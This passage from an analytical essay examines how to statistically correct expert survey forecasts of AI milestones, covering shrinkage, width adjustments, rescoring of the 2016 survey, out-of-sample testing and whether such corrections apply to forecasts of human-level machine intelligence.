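The shift is uncertain too. A 95% interval for the fitted multiplier of 1.18 would run from about 0.9 to 1.5 if the 32 milestones were independent, and from about 0.6 to 2.4 if their correlation were 0.5. These data can't show whether the experts' dates should be earlier, later or left alone.

Fitting the correction to a single survey round also makes the width too small if all the milestones in that round share an error. The shared error looks like a bias, so the fit puts it into a, and only the differences between milestones determine the width. If half of the error variance is shared, the fitted width will be about 71% of the correct one, however many milestones the survey includes. The next round will have a different shared error, which the corrected forecast won't have allowed for. To measure how much the shared error varies, an analyst needs several rounds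 conducted under different conditions.

### Making the correction smaller

When outcomes are scarce, an analyst can pull the fitted coefficients back towards the values that leave the forecast unchanged. This is called shrinkage. If V is the variance of the biases that the analyst would have expected before seeing the data, and SE is the standard error of the fitted shift $\hat a$, the shrunken estimate is

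$$a_{\text{shrunk}}=\frac{V}{V+\mathrm{SE}^2}\,\hat a.$$

A precise estimate stays nearly as it was, while a noisy one moves most of the way to zero.

Suppose the analyst thinks that panels are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which makes V about 0.16. With correlated milestones, the standard error is about 0.37 and the formula keeps 55% of the fitted shift, so the multiplier falls from 1.18 to 1.09. If the milestones were independent, the multiplier would fall only to 1.16, but nobody has measured how correlated they are.

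The other way to save data is to fit fewer coefficients. One version leaves the centre alone and multiplies the width by a single number k:

$$\log T\sim\mathcal N(M,\;k^2S^2).$$

Another correction keeps the panel's own variance and adds a constant to it, as BMA did in the euro-area test. When a panel agrees closely, multiplying its variance still leaves a narrow distribution, whereas adding a constant guarantees a minimum width. Adding a constant is therefore safer if the experts agree because they share information.

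Results from economic surveys support adjusting the width of the forecasts first, because moving their centre rarely helped. But estimating even this one coefficient requires a few independent outcomes. If a fit to AI milestones gives a width multiplier of 2, the analyst's prior expectation is no change, and both have a standard error of 0.5 on a log scale, shrinkage would reduce the multiplier to 1.4. A prior that panels are usually overconfident would give a larger multiplier, so with data this scarce the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior.

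### Shifting the 2016 forecasts

Levermore crudely tested a location correction by rescoring the 2016 experts' forecasts with all their dates moved earlier or later by the same factor. This left the order of the milestones and the relative gaps between them unchanged. The unshifted forecasts had the best Brier score.

The table gives Levermore's scores beside scores recalculated from his published forecasts and verdicts. The recalculation counts any probability below the experts' 10% point as zero. The last column treats the milestone of writing a high-marks history essay as reached.

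| Experts' times | Levermore's score | Recalculated | Recalculated, essay reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Unshifted | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Levermore's summary gives 0.26 instead of 0.27 for the largest delay, a trivial discrepancy. The gaps in the top two rows matter more. The published table reproduces the other scores but not the heavy penalties for earlier dates.

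Levermore concluded that the results should make people somewhat more sceptical of estimates more than 1.5 times sooner or later than the experts'. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 32 related milestones, especially when changing one verdict can noticeably change the score. The unshifted score was 0.19 in the uncorrected version, Levermore (2023), *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Readers then persuaded Levermore to change the verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining the moves in a game. The score rose to 0.21 entirely because of the second change, since the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

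The verdict on the essay matters even more. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was good enough, but left the verdict unchanged because Microsoft had released it too late for the February 2023 deadline. Counting the essay as achieved would have raised the experts' score to 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 that the recalculation gives for dates 1.5 times sooner. The case against a large shift towards earlier dates therefore depends almost entirely on the verdict on this one essay.

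Later outcomes weaken it further. AI was almost certainly able to win the Putnam competition within about ten years of the survey, but the experts had given even odds of this happening within 35 years. Dividing those 35 years by 1.5 would have moved the date to 2039, which is still far too late. A correct forecast would have required multiplying them by less than a third, well outside the range Levermore considered plausible.

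The model fitted to all 32 milestones in 2023 would have done worse than the experts on the Putnam milestone. It moved their dates later and would have given AI about a 0.4% chance of reaching that milestone by November 2026. Respondents to the fixed-years form had given a 5% chance within ten years.

Answers to that form could first be checked in mid-2026, when the earliest of its dates arrived. The experts' ten-year probabilities for the 32 milestones add up to 12.9, which is the number they expected AI to reach by then. Levermore counted ten reached by February 2023, and the essay and Putnam milestones bring the total to 12. One more from the remaining 20 would put the total just above the forecast. That seems likely after nearly four years of progress, but confirming it would require checking each milestone against its original wording. The fixed-probabilities form implied 18 or 19, so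 a total between the two forecasts could show that its respondents were too optimistic about AI progress and the other group too pessimistic.

### A fair test

A correction is trustworthy only if it improves forecasts that were not used to fit it. ESPAI allows such a test because AI Impacts repeated many questions with the same wording. An analyst would fit the coefficients to the 2016 round and apply them to the 2022 round, then refit them to both rounds and apply the result to the 2023 round. Each fit could use only outcomes known when the next survey closed.

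The first step would probably have failed. The model moves the 2016 forecasts later when it is fitted to outcomes up to 2023, and it would have moved them further if fitted to the outcomes known in summer 2022, because AI had reached fewer milestones by then. But the 2022 experts' forecasts were already too late. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived before their median forecast dates and none had arrived late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. These errors are closer to a single surprise than to nine independent ones, because three of the milestones had been reached before the survey and ChatGPT accounts for most of the others.

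The test has to handle milestones that are still open when the scoring ends. The ordinary CRPS needs an arrival date, but a version that stops at a horizon H does not:

$$\int_0^H\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge T\}\bigr)^2\,dt.$$

Here F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival within t years. If the milestone hasn't arrived by H, the indicator is zero throughout, and the score adds up the squared probabilities of earlier arrival. The analyst should choose H before looking at the results.

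Comparing the fitted correction with the raw pool and with a fixed widening of that pool would show what the fit contributes. The analyst would choose the fixed widening, for example a factor of 1.5, in advance and without using any AI outcomes. If the fitted correction can't beat the fixed widening, the outcomes have added nothing beyond a general suspicion of overconfidence.

The third is trend extrapolation, which was hard to beat in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For a benchmark score or METR's time horizon, the analyst can extend the recent trend. For yes-or-no milestones, a simple substitute is the rate at which past milestones were reached. Ten of the 32 milestones were reached in 6.5 years, which implies a chance of about 6% a year for each remaining one. This rule gives every remaining milestone the same chance regardless of what it is, so an expert panel ought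 to beat it.

The analyst must also settle on one method of combining answers, because a correction for one pool may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the parameters of respondents' gamma curves, which gave a 50% chance of reaching the Atari milestone by late 2033. The raw medians from both forms of the 2016 question gave the same chance by 2026. The analyst must also report results separately for each form of the question, since an average would hide the fact that a correction helped only one.

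Independent judges should decide whether each milestone has been met without seeing the forecasts. When estimating how much of an improvement is due to luck, the analyst should group related milestones together.

A short test could detect severe overconfidence but little else. If a panel's 70% intervals are half as wide as they should be, they contain about 40% of outcomes. With ten independent outcomes, four or fewer would fall inside such a panel's intervals about 63% of the time, compared with 5% for a calibrated panel. Each round of ESPAI so far has probably produced fewer than ten independent outcomes. Detecting milder errors, or small differences in CRPS between two reasonable corrections, would take far longer.

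LEAP could produce usable results sooner, because its questions about benchmark scores and time horizons have definite dates and numbers. An analyst could fit a width to the questions that settle in 2026 and test it on those that settle in 2027. AI Digest's annual survey could provide a second test with different forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that some of the survey's respondents underestimated Cybench because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend, the kind of error the third comparison would expose.

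### From milestones to HLMI

Even if a correction passed this test on milestones a few years away, an analyst would still have to decide whether to apply it to HLMI.

The argument for doing so is that panels are often overconfident. Economists in Europe and the United States gave distributions that were too narrow, and forecasters of AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022 gave low probabilities to the results that occurred. If the cause is a general habit of judgement, it should affect long-range forecasts too. A single width coefficient might correct for it without assuming that HLMI will come early or late.

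Widening also does fairly little harm when it is unnecessary. For a normal forecast with the right centre, widening by a factor of 1.5 worsens expected CRPS by 5% if the original width was right, and improves it by slightly more than 5% if the original was half as wide as it should have been. Users who care about an unusually early arrival may benefit more from widening.

But forecasters are not always overconfident. AI Digest's 80% intervals contained 77% of outcomes, and one early set of Metaculus questions showed underconfidence. Unlike the distributions that needed widening in economics, the HLMI pool already includes differences of decades between respondents' forecasts. If those forecasts were individually calibrated, the pool would need narrowing.

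The evidence linking milestones to human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is also weak. Zhang and colleagues tested whether researchers who expected milestones later also expected HLMI later, and found no significant correlation (p = 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the test). Researchers seem to use different beliefs to forecast a song or a computer game than to forecast HLMI. An error in milestone dates therefore gives little reason to shift the HLMI date. The weak link matters less for a width correction, since people could be overconfident about both subjects without their dates being related.

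A shift is even harder to justify because the pace of progress is changing. A shift fitted to the 2016 milestones, as judged in 2023, would move the HLMI forecast from 2047 to about 2051. But milestones reached sooner than expected after the 2022 survey suggest an earlier date, and METR's estimate that time horizons now double every 3.6 months suggests that forecast errors from slower years may not be typical of future errors. Fitting only recent outcomes would help account for the changing pace but leave even fewer data.

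The logarithmic model also assumes that a 40-year forecast is wrong by about the same factor as a five-year forecast, which no current outcome can test. The Putnam result suggests larger errors at longer horizons, but no milestone forecast for a distant date has had time to come late. The 2016 survey's 20-year probabilities can be checked in 2036. If HLMI arrives before then, there will be no HLMI forecasts left to correct, and if it doesn't, the outcomes will still be for other milestones.
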